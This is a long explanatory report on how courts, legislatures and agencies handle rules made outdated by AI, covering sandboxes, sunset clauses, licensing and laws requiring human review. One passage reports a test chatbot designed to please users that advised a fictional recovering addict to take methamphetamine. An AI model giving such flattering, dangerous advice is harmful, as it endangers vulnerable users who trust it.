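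A court would first ask whether the statute still fits the surrounding statutes, court decisions and principles, which Calabresi called the legal topography. It would then ask whether today's legislature would pass the statute again. Neither question is the same as asking whether a factual premise has failed. MacIsaac explains that Calabresi rejected the old maxim as a test for statutes because it would strike down laws that have acquired new reasons and might spare laws that keep a plausible reason but no longer fit. Calabresi also rejected Jack Davies's proposal to let courts revise any statute more than 20 years old. *Calabresian Sunset* (Hutchinson and Morgan, 1982) explains that age is a poor guide because some old laws are sound and some newer ones need attention long before they are 20 years old.

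New York's one-hand rule, section 1226, shows how hard the two questions can be to answer. The state's 2026 law on fees treats hands-free driving as an ordinary feature of a car, which suggests that the rule no longer fits. But the legislature recently considered driverless cars and chose only to extend its testing programme. A judge could not easily tell whether the rule survives through inertia or because enough legislators still want it.

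Critics objected that judges have no democratic authority to revise what elected representatives passed. Calabresi answered that the legislature would still have final authority, because it could re-enact the statute. He also argued that judges are better trained than legislators or agencies to see whether a law fits with the rest of the law. MacIsaac replies that being good at a task does not give anybody the right to do it, and that fit with the rest of the law is too vague a test to stop judges from following their own values.

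Re-enactment is also an unreliable safeguard. If inertia keeps an outdated statute in force, it can also keep a bad judicial revision in force, and MacIsaac asks why a bill to restore the statute would not get stuck in committee like any other. The bill's chances depend largely on who would have to campaign for it. If a court struck down a rule that taxi drivers valued, their union could probably get a bill introduced, but patients who had lost a protection they had never heard of probably could not. According to Salvador, American courts never fully adopted Calabresi's proposal.

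### Old agency rules after 2024

Two Supreme Court decisions in 2024 made it easier to challenge old federal regulations. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended *Chevron* deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. Under *Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System*, the usual six-year limit for suing over a regulation starts when the regulation first injures the person suing. Corner Post, a truck stop in North Dakota that opened in 2018, could therefore challenge a 2011 rule on debit card fees.

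Together, the decisions let a new AI company challenge a regulation from the 1980s without the court deferring to the agency's reading of the law. But the company would normally have to show that the regulation was unlawful when the agency made it. In August 2025 a federal judge ruled for Corner Post, finding that the Federal Reserve's 2011 regulation let banks recover costs that Congress had not allowed. Corner Post did not have to show that anything about debit cards had changed since 2011. The judge paused the ruling for an appeal.

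*Corner Post* also does not change shorter deadlines in other statutes. A challenge to a federal vehicle safety standard, for example, is due within 59 days of the order that sets it, so the decision does not allow new challenges to the old rules on brake pedals. *Loper Bright* can work against AI companies. If the Food and Drug Administration decided that software could be a "practitioner licensed by law" to prescribe drugs, opponents could sue, and the court would not have to defer to the agency.

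Changed facts are more useful in a challenge to an agency's refusal to change a regulation. Anyone may petition a federal agency to amend or repeal a regulation, and can sue if it refuses. Courts rarely overturn such refusals, but one recognised ground is that an important factual premise of the regulation has disappeared. In *American Horse Protection Association v. Lyng* (1987), a federal appeals court found that the Department of Agriculture had not adequately explained why it would not tighten its rules on devices that injure show horses, after a study had cast doubt on those rules. In such cases, the court usually tells the agency to reconsider the rule rather than rewriting it.

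### What an AI company would have to prove

In its lawsuit over warning triangles, Aurora came close to arguing that automation had removed a rule's basis. But it was challenging the refusal of an exemption, and it received a waiver before any court ruled on the point. OpenAI's defence against Nippon Life does not depend on changed facts. No party in either case asked a court to hold that AI had made a previously valid statute unconstitutional.

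A company that did ask a court to strike down an outdated rule would need far stronger evidence than a legislature needs to repeal it. In the tax example, the licence costs far more than it saves once the software arrives, so a legislature has good reason to repeal it. But a court applying the rational basis test would almost certainly uphold it, because it still prevents some errors. A legislator could also reasonably fear a shared software fault, even without good evidence of how likely one is. The company would have to show that no reasonable legislator could still expect the licence to serve any useful purpose.

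Disputed evidence would usually not be enough to strike down a statute, since a real dispute makes the question debatable and the statute survives. That is a serious problem for AI companies, because much of the evidence about their products comes from them. Software also changes quickly, so a court might rule on a version that nobody uses any more.

The most promising claim would concern a narrow rule with one known purpose and a product that officials can easily identify. An example is the requirement that a car without manual controls have a gear display. But NHTSA has already proposed to drop that requirement, and an agency will often act on evidence this clear before a court has to.

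A company could also argue, as in Milnot, that the law already allows similar products. If Utah let one company's software renew prescriptions and prosecuted a rival with an equally good record, the rival would have a reasonable argument. The state could answer that it supervises the first company under a pilot agreement, which is probably a rational distinction. Chatbots that give legal advice are a weaker comparison for somebody like Upsolve's pastor, because officials may have tolerated them without making them lawful.

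Even a company that wins gets a limited remedy. Morgan freed Milnot from the ban but left open whether its labels were proper, so regulators could still challenge them. A judge who found California's ban on unaccompanied minors in robotaxis irrational could set it aside, but could not write a new rule on how quickly an adult must reach a stranded child.

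## How legislatures and agencies revise outdated rules

A judge can set a rule aside, but legislatures and agencies can also replace it with a better one. They have four main instruments. An amendment changes or repeals the rule for everyone. A waiver excuses a named party from a rule that stays in force for others. A regulatory sandbox allows a supervised trial, such as Utah's pilot with Doctronic. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

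| Instrument | Speed | Evidence it produces | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | One legislative session to several decades | None by itself | Removes a protection for everyone at once |
| Waiver | Months to a few years | Whatever the agency demands as a condition | Favours companies that can afford to apply |
| Sandbox | Months to set up, then up to three years in Utah | Records of real use, mostly from the company | Too small to reveal rare harm, or never ends |
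| Sunset clause | On a date fixed in advance | A review, if somebody pays for one | Automatic renewal, or expiry by accident |

An amendment makes sense when lawmakers already know enough to write the new rule, as they do for gear displays in cars without driver controls. It can pass quickly if nobody objects, but several bills to change New York's requirement that drivers keep one hand on the wheel have failed.

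An agency can grant a waiver before it knows whether the rule is wrong for everyone. The FAA did this for long flights by twin-engined airliners, and took 22 years to make the programme permanent. But waivers are unfair to competitors. NHTSA's exemption procedure helped Zoox, but every other company has to apply for its own exemption. An agency can reduce this unfairness by letting other companies use the same exemption once they notify the agency, as Aurora proposed for its warning beacons.

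### Utah's sandbox

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) lets anyone who uses or wants to use AI in the state apply to the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy for temporary relief from a state law or rule. The office grants relief through an agreement that the agency responsible for the rule must also sign. The agreement can waive the rule, reduce the fines for breaking it, or give the applicant time to correct a violation before any penalty. Laws and rules that the agreement doesn't mention stay in force.

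An applicant must show that it has the technical skill and money to run the test and a plan to monitor and reduce the risks, and that the test is suitably limited in size and length. It must also show potential benefits to consumers that "may outweigh" the risks, which is not a demanding standard. *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, a public guide from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, describes a stricter standard, in which likely benefits must outweigh the risks.

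Zach Boyd, who directs the office, told Fierce Healthcare that some applicants want to do something the law forbids, but contend that "the legislative intent would not have been to block that kind of deployment". Asking what legislators intended works well for New York's one-hand rule, since those who passed it almost certainly did not mean to ban driverless cars. It is less helpful with prescriptions, because lawmakers who let only licensed people prescribe may have cared only about patients' safety, or may also have wanted a person to answer for each decision. This test also does not account for any purpose that a rule has acquired since it was passed. And lawmakers who never meant to block a product might have done so if they had known how it would perform, so the office still has to judge the risk.

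An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice, for 12 months each time. The office must audit each company regularly and can end an agreement at any time for any reason. By 30 November each year, it has to report its findings to a legislative committee and recommend legislation.

If the legislature hasn't changed the law after three years, the waiver ends and the company has to follow the ordinary rules again. A sandbox can also lead to new rules as well as to repeal, as the office's early work on mental health shows. Its first agreement was with ElizaChat, which was developing a wellness app that schools could offer to teenagers (The Enterprise's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signs first regulatory mitigation agreement*). The office also studied AI in mental health care and drafted legislation for the 2025 session (Pluribus News' *Q&A*). That year Utah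 passed the first American law on mental health chatbots, which includes limits on selling users' data. Pluribus News also reported the law's passage.

Another Utah pilot tests a premise behind scope-of-practice rules, that only a dentist can make certain diagnoses reliably. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Utah works to keep AI from getting 'stuck' in regulation* (2026) describes how Dentacor, a company that treats poor patients, lets dental hygienists make these diagnoses with software that reads X-rays. If the hygienist and the software agree, no dentist has to be involved. The weakness is that hygienists who defer to the software, as inexperienced radiologists did in the mammography experiment, will also agree with its errors.

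In 2026 Utah made its sandbox less like a research program and more like ordinary permission to operate. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) allowed two extensions instead of the one allowed under the 2024 law. It also removed the duty to work with companies on benchmarks and to assess the outcomes of participation, as well as the instruction to choose companies partly by how useful their technology was to the office's research. The office must still audit companies and report outcomes, but without benchmarks, a company and the state can more easily disagree afterwards about whether a pilot succeeded.

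The amendments also introduced a useful alternative to a waiver, the "joint interpretation agreement", in which the state explains in writing how an unclear law applies to a product without suspending it. Courts, schools and local governments can now sign agreements as well. Because Utah's supreme court regulates legal practice, this presumably gives the state a way to test legal chatbots.

### When a trial is worth the delay

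A trial postpones a decision, so it has to improve the decision enough to justify the wait. In the invented tax example, repealing the licence would gain the state $130 million a year if the software works as well as it appears to. Suppose legislators think there is a 70% chance of this, and a 30% chance that ordinary customers would do so badly with the software that repeal would lose $200 million a year. Repealing the licence immediately would gain $31 million a year on average, or $310 million over ten years.

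If a small two-year trial showed whether the software was safe, legislators would repeal the licence only if it was. That would gain an average of $91 million a year for the remaining eight years, or $728 million in total. But if the trial would produce good results whether or not the software was safe, legislators would repeal the licence in either case and gain only $248 million. Such a trial is worse than no trial. If the state keeps extending a trial, people outside the trial gain almost nothing.

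A trial is most likely to be uninformative if the company supplies the data, as Doctronic did. Utah's office promises not to take a company's word for what its product does, but according to its guide, its audits rely on the reporting built into each agreement. An auditor who checks only the cases a company reports will miss patients the company never heard from again. The office could contact a random sample of users itself or, with users' consent, match their names against hospital records.

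Small samples are harder to avoid, because a cautious regulator wants few people exposed to an untested product. States could pool their results. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that Texas and Wyoming have similar programmes. If ten states each followed 1,250 patients using the same software and no patient was seriously harmed, the highest plausible rate of serious harm would fall from 0.24% for one state to about 0.024% for all ten. The states would first have to agree on what counts as serious harm, and the company would have to keep the software unchanged during the follow-up.

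### What evaluations of earlier sandboxes found

Financial regulators have the longest experience with regulatory sandboxes. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016 for firms to test new financial products. A year later, it reported that about 90% of the firms that completed tests in the first group had continued towards a wider launch. In a 2020 study, Giulio Cornelli and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox than comparable firms that had not.

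The money these firms raised is decent evidence that a sandbox helps the companies in it. Investors may prefer a firm that a regulator has looked at, and they have less reason to fear that its product will turn out to be illegal. But the fundraising doesn't show that customers were better off, or that any rule was unnecessary. The FCA had also chosen firms it thought promising, so many of them might have launched anyway.

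The British government's case for its new sandboxes has the same limitation. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *New regulatory sandbox powers*, the government says that schemes in Singapore and Canada have "boosted investor confidence and reduced time-to-market". The Stanford review of Utah's legal services sandbox was more relevant because it looked for harm to consumers.

A better evaluation of a sandbox would choose a measure of harm before the trial, then use it to compare participants with people served under the ordinary rules. It would also count how many trials led to a change in the law and how many led the regulator to keep the rule. A sandbox whose trials never led the regulator to keep a rule would deserve suspicion.

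### The SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas proposed a federal version, the *SANDBOX Act*, in September 2025. The bill would put OSTP, the White House's science office, in charge of waivers from federal regulations. Companies would have to explain the benefits and foreseeable risks of their projects, tell the public that they were in the sandbox, and report any harm within 72 hours. Each waiver would last up to two years and could be renewed for a total of up to ten years. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*, companies would remain open to civil lawsuits, and the programme would end after 12 years unless Congress renewed it.

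Cruz's bill differs from Utah's approach mainly in who has to agree to a waiver. In Utah, the agency that enforces the rule has to sign it. An advocacy group quoted in Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight* objects that under Cruz's bill, a company would get its waiver automatically if the agency did not act within 90 days, and OSTP's director could overrule an agency that refused. OSTP could also recommend regulations for Congress to repeal or amend on a fast track.

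The deadline addresses a real problem, agency delay, which General Motors encountered when it applied to NHTSA. But approval by default makes the public bear the consequences of delay, even where the agency was slow because it had too few staff or too little data. Requiring a reasoned answer by the deadline, with a right to go to court if none came, would put pressure on the agency without approving anything unexamined. Ten years also seems too long for an experiment, because competitors would spend that time following a rule that one company didn't have to follow.

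Supporters see the waivers as a source of evidence. The R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* points out that OSTP would have to tell Congress which waivers it had granted and how well they had worked. Critics see the waivers as a general tool for deregulation, and the Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls the mechanism unprecedented. Both could be right, because the value of the reports would depend on who collected the data and whether OSTP was willing to report that some waivers it had approved had gone badly.

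The bill has made little progress, even though Cruz chairs the committee that received it and, according to Kraus's *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (2026), may be the Senate's most influential member on AI. As of May 2026, its latest recorded action was its referral to that committee, according to Legisletter's *S. 2750*. It was still a proposal when the Center for American Progress criticised it in September, and Congress does not appear to have passed it since. In a related dispute, a coalition of civil rights, labour and consumer groups urged the Senate in August to remove the AI sandbox provisions from the CLARITY Act, a bill mainly about digital assets, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026).

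### Britain's AI Growth Lab

In October 2025 the British government asked for views on an "AI Growth Lab", in which companies could use AI products with real customers under temporarily modified rules. techUK's *AI Growth Labs could accelerate AI innovation and deployment* explains that the government might run one central lab, or let regulators each run a lab in their own field. A central lab suits a product that falls under several regulators, such as a delivery robot that uses the pavement and films passers-by, but a specialist regulator is more likely to know why its rules exist.

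The UK government would need new powers from Parliament to suspend legislation, and in May 2026 it announced a Regulating for Growth Bill to provide them. If a test showed that an approach was safe and effective, ministers could then make the change permanent, according to the government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026). Wiggin, a law firm, notes that the original proposal would have made such changes permanent through secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers Parliament has already given them. This would be much faster than Utah's route, where the legislature has to pass a new law, but it would also give Parliament less chance to ask about a purpose of the law that the test didn't measure. The government says the Bill "is not about deregulation", as quoted in the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *King's Speech 2026 briefing* (2026).

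So far the UK government has started only an advisory version of the AI Growth Lab. Announced in June 2026, it begins with legal services, and four regulators give participants guidance. Legal requirements "will remain the same", according to the government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* (2026). The advisory version is therefore closer to Utah's interpretation agreements than to a sandbox that waives rules. It may still help, since some companies hold back when they can't tell what the law requires, but it can't show what would happen without a rule.

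In September the new Chancellor, John Healey, again promised powers to help businesses test and scale technologies (HM Treasury, *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth*, 2026). The Bill does not appear to have reached Parliament by early December.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so an outdated law can't stay in force just because legislators do nothing. In theory, this forces them to ask whether the reason for the law still holds.

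Legislatures usually renew laws and agencies that are due to expire. McKinley, in *Sunrises without Sunsets* (1995), concluded that sunset provisions, which end a law or agency on a set date unless it is renewed, "have not been very effective". His main example is the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a federal regulator that Congress created in 1974 and had to review after four years. At the review, one senator called it the most messed-up agency in the government, and Congress's auditors were also highly critical. Congress renewed it anyway, and by 1995 its staff had doubled. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled American air fares and routes for about 40 years, did close in 1985, but Congress had already decided to deregulate airlines in 1978, before the closing date could prompt a review.

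About 36 states passed sunset review laws for occupational licences from the 1970s on, and about half later repealed or suspended them, largely because the reviews took so much time and money. Reviewers seldom recommended ending a licence, and when they did, legislators usually ignored them. This account comes from the economists Thornton and Timmons (2015), in *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States*. Hawaii's auditor recommended at least three times that the state stop licensing barbers and beauty workers, and the legislature refused each time. Maryland's reviewers recommended ending the licence for foresters in 1982, 1992 and 2012.

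Texas has the best-known sunset system. Its Sunset Advisory Commission has reviewed state agencies since the late 1970s, normally every 12 years, and the legislature has abolished about 40 of them and merged or moved about 50 more. The commission may be influential because ten of its 12 members are legislators, who can take its proposals into the chamber. It has had less success ending licences. A 2013 law required it to consider whether each licence serves a defined public interest and whether something less restrictive would do. In 2014 its staff recommended ending the licences of six health occupations, including dietitians and respiratory therapists, but in 2015 the legislature kept all six and moved them to other agencies.

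A sunset clause can also end a law that almost everybody wants. In 2019 Texas legislators couldn't agree on a bill to move plumbing licences to another agency, so the plumbing board was due to close, even though nobody had shown that untrained plumbers were now safe. Governor Greg Abbott used his disaster powers to keep it open by executive order, arguing that Texas needed plumbers to rebuild after Hurricane Harvey.

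Sunset clauses suit permissions better than protections, because people may get hurt if a safety rule lapses by accident, while a company loses some business if a sandbox waiver does. But legislators can renew a temporary permission out of habit, as New York's may have done with the state's one-year trial of self-driving cars. An expiry date would be more useful if the law also specified what evidence legislators must have before renewing and who must collect it.

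### Why outdated rules last

Thornton and Timmons looked for every case since about 1975 in which an American state stopped requiring a licence for an occupation, though the oldest one they include dates from 1972. They found eight:

- barbers and interior designers in Alabama
- funeral directors, private investigators and egg candlers in Colorado
- naturopaths in Virginia
- watchmakers in Minnesota and in Wisconsin

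Courts removed two of these licences, those for private investigators and interior designers. In four of the eight cases, people soon tried to bring the licence back, and Alabama's barbers succeeded in 2013. The search may have missed some quiet repeals, and a low count of repeals doesn't prove that many licences are outdated, since some still serve their purpose. But hundreds of licences existed, and it is hard to believe that only eight had stopped being worthwhile.

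The usual explanation for why outdated licensing rules survive is that each licence holder would lose a lot from repeal, while everyone else would gain little. Suppose the state in the tax example has five million adults and 10,000 licensed preparers, and the licence costs the public $150 million a year, including $100 million in higher fees. Repeal would save the average adult $30 a year and cost the average preparer $10,000. The preparers will hire a lobbyist to oppose the repeal bill, which hardly anyone else will know about.

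Thornton and Timmons add two reasons. The first is that licensing boards usually pay for themselves through fees, so repeal can cost the state money. Critics of a 2012 Indiana bill said it would cost the state more than $1 million, and its sponsor withdrew it after a week. The second, which they take from the economist William White, is that repeal lowers practitioners' incomes faster than licensing raises them. When a state creates a licence, it usually exempts people already doing the work, so competition falls and incomes rise only slowly, but when it ends a licence, newcomers can enter at once.

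Officials have similar incentives. *Taming Leviathan* (Kingman and Vadera, 2026) argues that British governments face constant pressure to regulate, while the costs fall on businesses, consumers and public services and don't appear in any department's budget. It recommends that the government measure those costs and hold the total steady. Officials would then have a reason to look for old rules to drop when they add new ones. But as Virginia's target showed, this approach rewards cutting any rule, whether or not it is sound.

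Several of the eight repeals fit the explanation well because hardly anyone was left to object. Virginia had four licensed naturopaths, Minnesota had fewer than 100 watchmakers, and the number of egg candlers in Colorado was falling. If AI shrinks a profession, its licence may become easy to repeal, but only after most of the harm from keeping it is over. Before that, people in the profession will have more reason than ever to defend the licence.

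### Firms that want repeal, and defenders who may be right

Companies that want a rule repealed also have concentrated gains. A company that sold most of the tax software might gain more from repeal than any single preparer would lose. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz's AI Policy Framework* includes praise for the SANDBOX Act from the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents technology companies. People whom a faulty product might harm are as scattered as those who pay too much for a licence, and just as unlikely to follow a committee hearing. The theory therefore predicts that legislatures and agencies will sometimes repeal sound rules as well as keep bad ones.

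If a group stands to gain from its argument, that is a reason to check the argument rather than dismiss it. The unions that complained about minors in Waymo's cars compete with Waymo, but a child in a stalled car without an adult is still a real problem. Workers may also know of dangers that don't appear in the statistics because the workers have been preventing them.

Colorado stopped licensing funeral directors in 1981, and state reviewers repeatedly advised against resuming it, arguing that there was "no evidence that a licensing board could improve existing oversight". In 2023 investigators found nearly 190 decaying bodies at a funeral home in Penrose whose owners had given some families fake ashes. The next year the legislature voted to restore licensing and introduced routine inspections. It isn't clear that a licence would have stopped the owners, since dishonest people can pass exams,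 but inspections would have had a better chance. Funeral directors who wanted licensing back stood to gain from less competition, but they had been right that the trade had too little oversight.

Colorado's repeal of the egg candlers' licence in the 1990s worked out better. Candlers hold eggs up to a light to look for defects. State reviewers noted that they worked for wholesalers, who had a commercial interest in selling eggs that met the standards, and the state still regulated how eggs were graded and sold. After the repeal, someone was still responsible for bad eggs, and buyers could soon tell if an egg was rotten. A grieving family can't check whose ashes are in an urn, and a patient who gets a prescription from software is in much the same position. Before a state drops the requirement for a licensed prescriber, it should decide who will check the software's work and who will pay when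 it is wrong.

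## New laws that require a human

New York required a hand on the wheel when nothing else could steer a car. Since 2025, legislators have written rules that require a person for work that software can already attempt. Some of these rules assume that AI makes more mistakes than people do, which can stop being true. Others assume that people are entitled to a human decision, or to someone accountable for it, and more accurate software doesn't change that.

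### Therapists and truck drivers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (2025), in effect since 1 August 2025, forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless the services "are conducted by an individual who is a licensed professional". Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes if they take full responsibility for it. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions by itself, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or "detect emotions or mental states". Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy are exempt.

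The Illinois General Assembly said the Act was meant to protect people from "unlicensed or unqualified providers, including unregulated artificial intelligence systems". There was some evidence of danger. Capitol Fax's *AI ‘therapy’ will soon be outlawed here* (2025) quotes a Washington Post report on a test chatbot that advised a fictional recovering addict to take a small amount of methamphetamine to get through the week. But researchers had designed that chatbot to please its users.

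A chatbot designed for therapy has done better. In a trial published in 2025, researchers at Dartmouth gave 106 adults access to Therabot and put another 104 on a waiting list. All had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51%, clearly more than among those on the waiting list. However, staff monitored the conversations, and the trial compared Therabot with no treatment rather than with a therapist.

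Illinois's ban will still apply even if later trials show that such software is as safe as a therapist, because only "an individual" can be a licensed professional. HB 5003, a 2026 bill in the Illinois General Assembly titled *An Act concerning regulation*, would let academic medical centres test AI in therapy. State officials would report on the results by July 2029, and the exemption would end in January 2030. ATA Action, a telehealth trade group, objects in its *IL HB 5003 Comment Letter* (2026) that patients could use software during its development but would lose access once the FDA had cleared it. Because the software could only supplement a licensed professional's services, the trials would also show little about people who use a chatbot alone, which is the danger the ban is meant to address. The bill went back to the House Rules Committee in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's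 *AI-Assisted Therapy Research* (2026).

The Act may also be meant to protect the jobs of the state's mental health workers, a purpose that no trial can test. National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025) quotes a description of the law as also protecting these jobs.

The dispute over driverless trucks is also about both safety and jobs. Chenoweth (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, reports that the industry promises fewer deaths and relief from a driver shortage, while critics fear crashes and lost work. In 2023 California's legislature passed AB 316, which would have required a "human safety operator" to be physically present in any autonomous vehicle over 10,000 pounds. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and vetoed a similar bill in 2024. In 2025 Boston city councillors proposed requiring a safety operator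 in all autonomous vehicles, not only trucks. The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued California's motor vehicle department in August 2026 over its new regulations.

A safety operator is useful only while paying attention. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking away from the road. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. A rule that requires a person in the cab can therefore also shift blame onto that person for a failure the company was better able to prevent.

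### Dismissals and other serious decisions

California's No Robo Bosses Act covers automated decision systems (ADS), which produce scores or recommendations that assist or replace a manager's judgement. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids an employer to "rely solely on an ADS" when it disciplines or dismisses someone. An employer that relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the result. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

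The worker must also receive a written notice with the contact details of a human who can give more information. The worker may ask for a description of the data behind the decision. Each violation carries a $500 civil penalty. Once a worker shows that an employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that it complied with the law or didn't primarily rely on the system.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) gives two kinds of reasons for the law, AI's errors and the principle that humans should control AI. For example, AI cameras in one company's delivery vans penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, and some drivers lost bonuses. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, also argued that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans". Better cameras would fix the problem with bonuses but would not address McNerney's argument.

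Business groups told the committee that the bill was expensive and poorly aimed at unfair dismissals. The legislature then weakened it. The June version required the reviewer to conduct an independent investigation and expressly covered independent contractors. The final version covers employees and lets the reviewer corroborate a score with the same data that produced it. A reviewer who only confirms that the system recorded three violations would not see that another driver was at fault, even if the van's footage showed it.

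A 2026 California bill on AI therapy, SB 903, also combined the two premises. Its author argued that AI can't match a therapist's judgement and that it "does not carry the legal or ethical responsibilities of a licensed professional", according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). Trials can test whether AI matches a therapist's judgement. A legislature could meet much of the concern about responsibility by making a company legally responsible for the software, as the Cicero Institute's model bill would do for medical AI. If AI matched therapists' judgement and a company were responsible for it, only people who think therapy should involve another human would still have a reason to want a ban.

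Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, override it and stop it. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match from remote biometric identification until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

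These duties would have applied from August 2026. An amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14's stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so its rationale depends largely on AI making mistakes. Since 2018, Europe's data protection law has gone further by giving people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, however accurate the processing is. The law professor Aziz Huq argued in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better. His argument is persuasive for someone who mainly wants the right answer, but less so for a worker who wants to explain to a person why she was late.

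### Whether reviewers catch the errors

In an experiment close to ordinary hiring, Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between job candidates with suggestions from a simulated AI. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI favoured one race, they chose candidates of that race up to 90% of the time.

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. A law that requires human review may therefore start to reduce accuracy around the time the software becomes more accurate than the reviewers.

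Reviewers can do well when they have information of their own. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault once made the software show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, though nobody had told them about the fault. The screeners were trained, knew the details of each call and had access to other records, while the people in Wilson's experiment had much less information.

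The order of work matters too. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, for example by having them decide before they saw it. These designs reduced overreliance more than simply explaining the suggestion did, but participants liked them less, so an employer free to choose would probably not choose them.

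Accuracy is also an imperfect measure for California's law, because a reviewer there can only stop a dismissal. Suppose software recommends 1,000 dismissals, of which 100 are mistaken. If reviewers did as well as the most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, they would stop 46 of the mistaken dismissals and about 162 of the 900 justified ones. The number of wrong decisions would rise from 100 to 216. But losing a job by mistake is usually much worse for a worker than keeping a poor worker is for an employer, so the review could still be worthwhile. Reviewers who did only as well as the least experienced radiologists would stop 20 mistaken dismissals and about 180 justified ones, making the review much less worthwhile.

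### The argument that oversight gives false comfort

Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore do harm by making it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm. The agency and the vendor can both say that a person has the final word, then blame that person when something goes wrong.

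Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and approve the justification and evidence before the agency started using the algorithm.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price defend a more limited role for human oversight in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They agree that adding a person often fails to improve a system, but point out that correcting errors is only one reason to do so. A person may also explain a decision, treat somebody with respect, take responsibility or slow a process down. They want lawmakers to specify the role and give the person what it requires, such as time, training and authority.

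Green's objection is strongest against rules that justify using a risky system on the grounds that a person will catch its mistakes. An agency that relies on this justification should test whether reviewers do catch them, for instance by inserting known errors and counting how many they find. His objection is weaker against a worker's right to contact a human, which can be useful even if the software is nearly always right. But that human needs some power to help. California's law requires the employer to name a person who can provide information, but it doesn't give the worker a right to appeal to that person.

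### Leaving it to general law

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that legislatures should rarely pass laws for a particular technology. In Dickinson's account, people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then regulate it, as they did with the printing press. Legislators act before they know how the technology will develop, and large companies help write the rules. Agencies then find the rules hard to update. One of his examples is Mississippi's age-verification law for social media, which led the small network Bluesky to withdraw from the state. Mastodon said it didn't have the means to comply.

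Dickinson would rely mainly on negligence, contract, fraud and criminal law, which apply no matter what tool a person uses. He accepts that legal change is sometimes necessary but thinks it should be "rare, modest, and general". The changing duty of care in the hypothetical clinic supports his view.

General law works less well where it never protected people. Most American workers can legally be fired for a mistaken reason or for no reason. A driver fired because of a faulty camera usually has no grounds to sue, so waiting for judges to adapt the old rules won't help. Therapy supports Dickinson's argument better, because states already had licensing and consumer protection laws. Even there, a client may not realise that bad advice made her worse.

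His argument also has little bearing on the old statutes that cause much of the trouble. Declining to pass new laws would leave New York's decades-old one-hand rule in place.

### Drafting rules that last longer

Safety rules that require a human to do a task go out of date easily. A performance standard instead specifies the required level of safety. For example, a state could require a company to show that its trucks crash no more often than trucks with careful drivers, instead of requiring an operator in every truck. This rule would stay useful if the software improved, and it would stop a company from running its trucks if the software got worse and they no longer met the standard.

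Performance standards depend on measuring results, which is hard to do before people get hurt. New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with performance standards in the early 1990s, including one for keeping water out. Builders used new designs and materials that inspectors couldn't judge well in advance, and many houses rotted. A 2009 estimate put the cost at NZ$11.3 billion.

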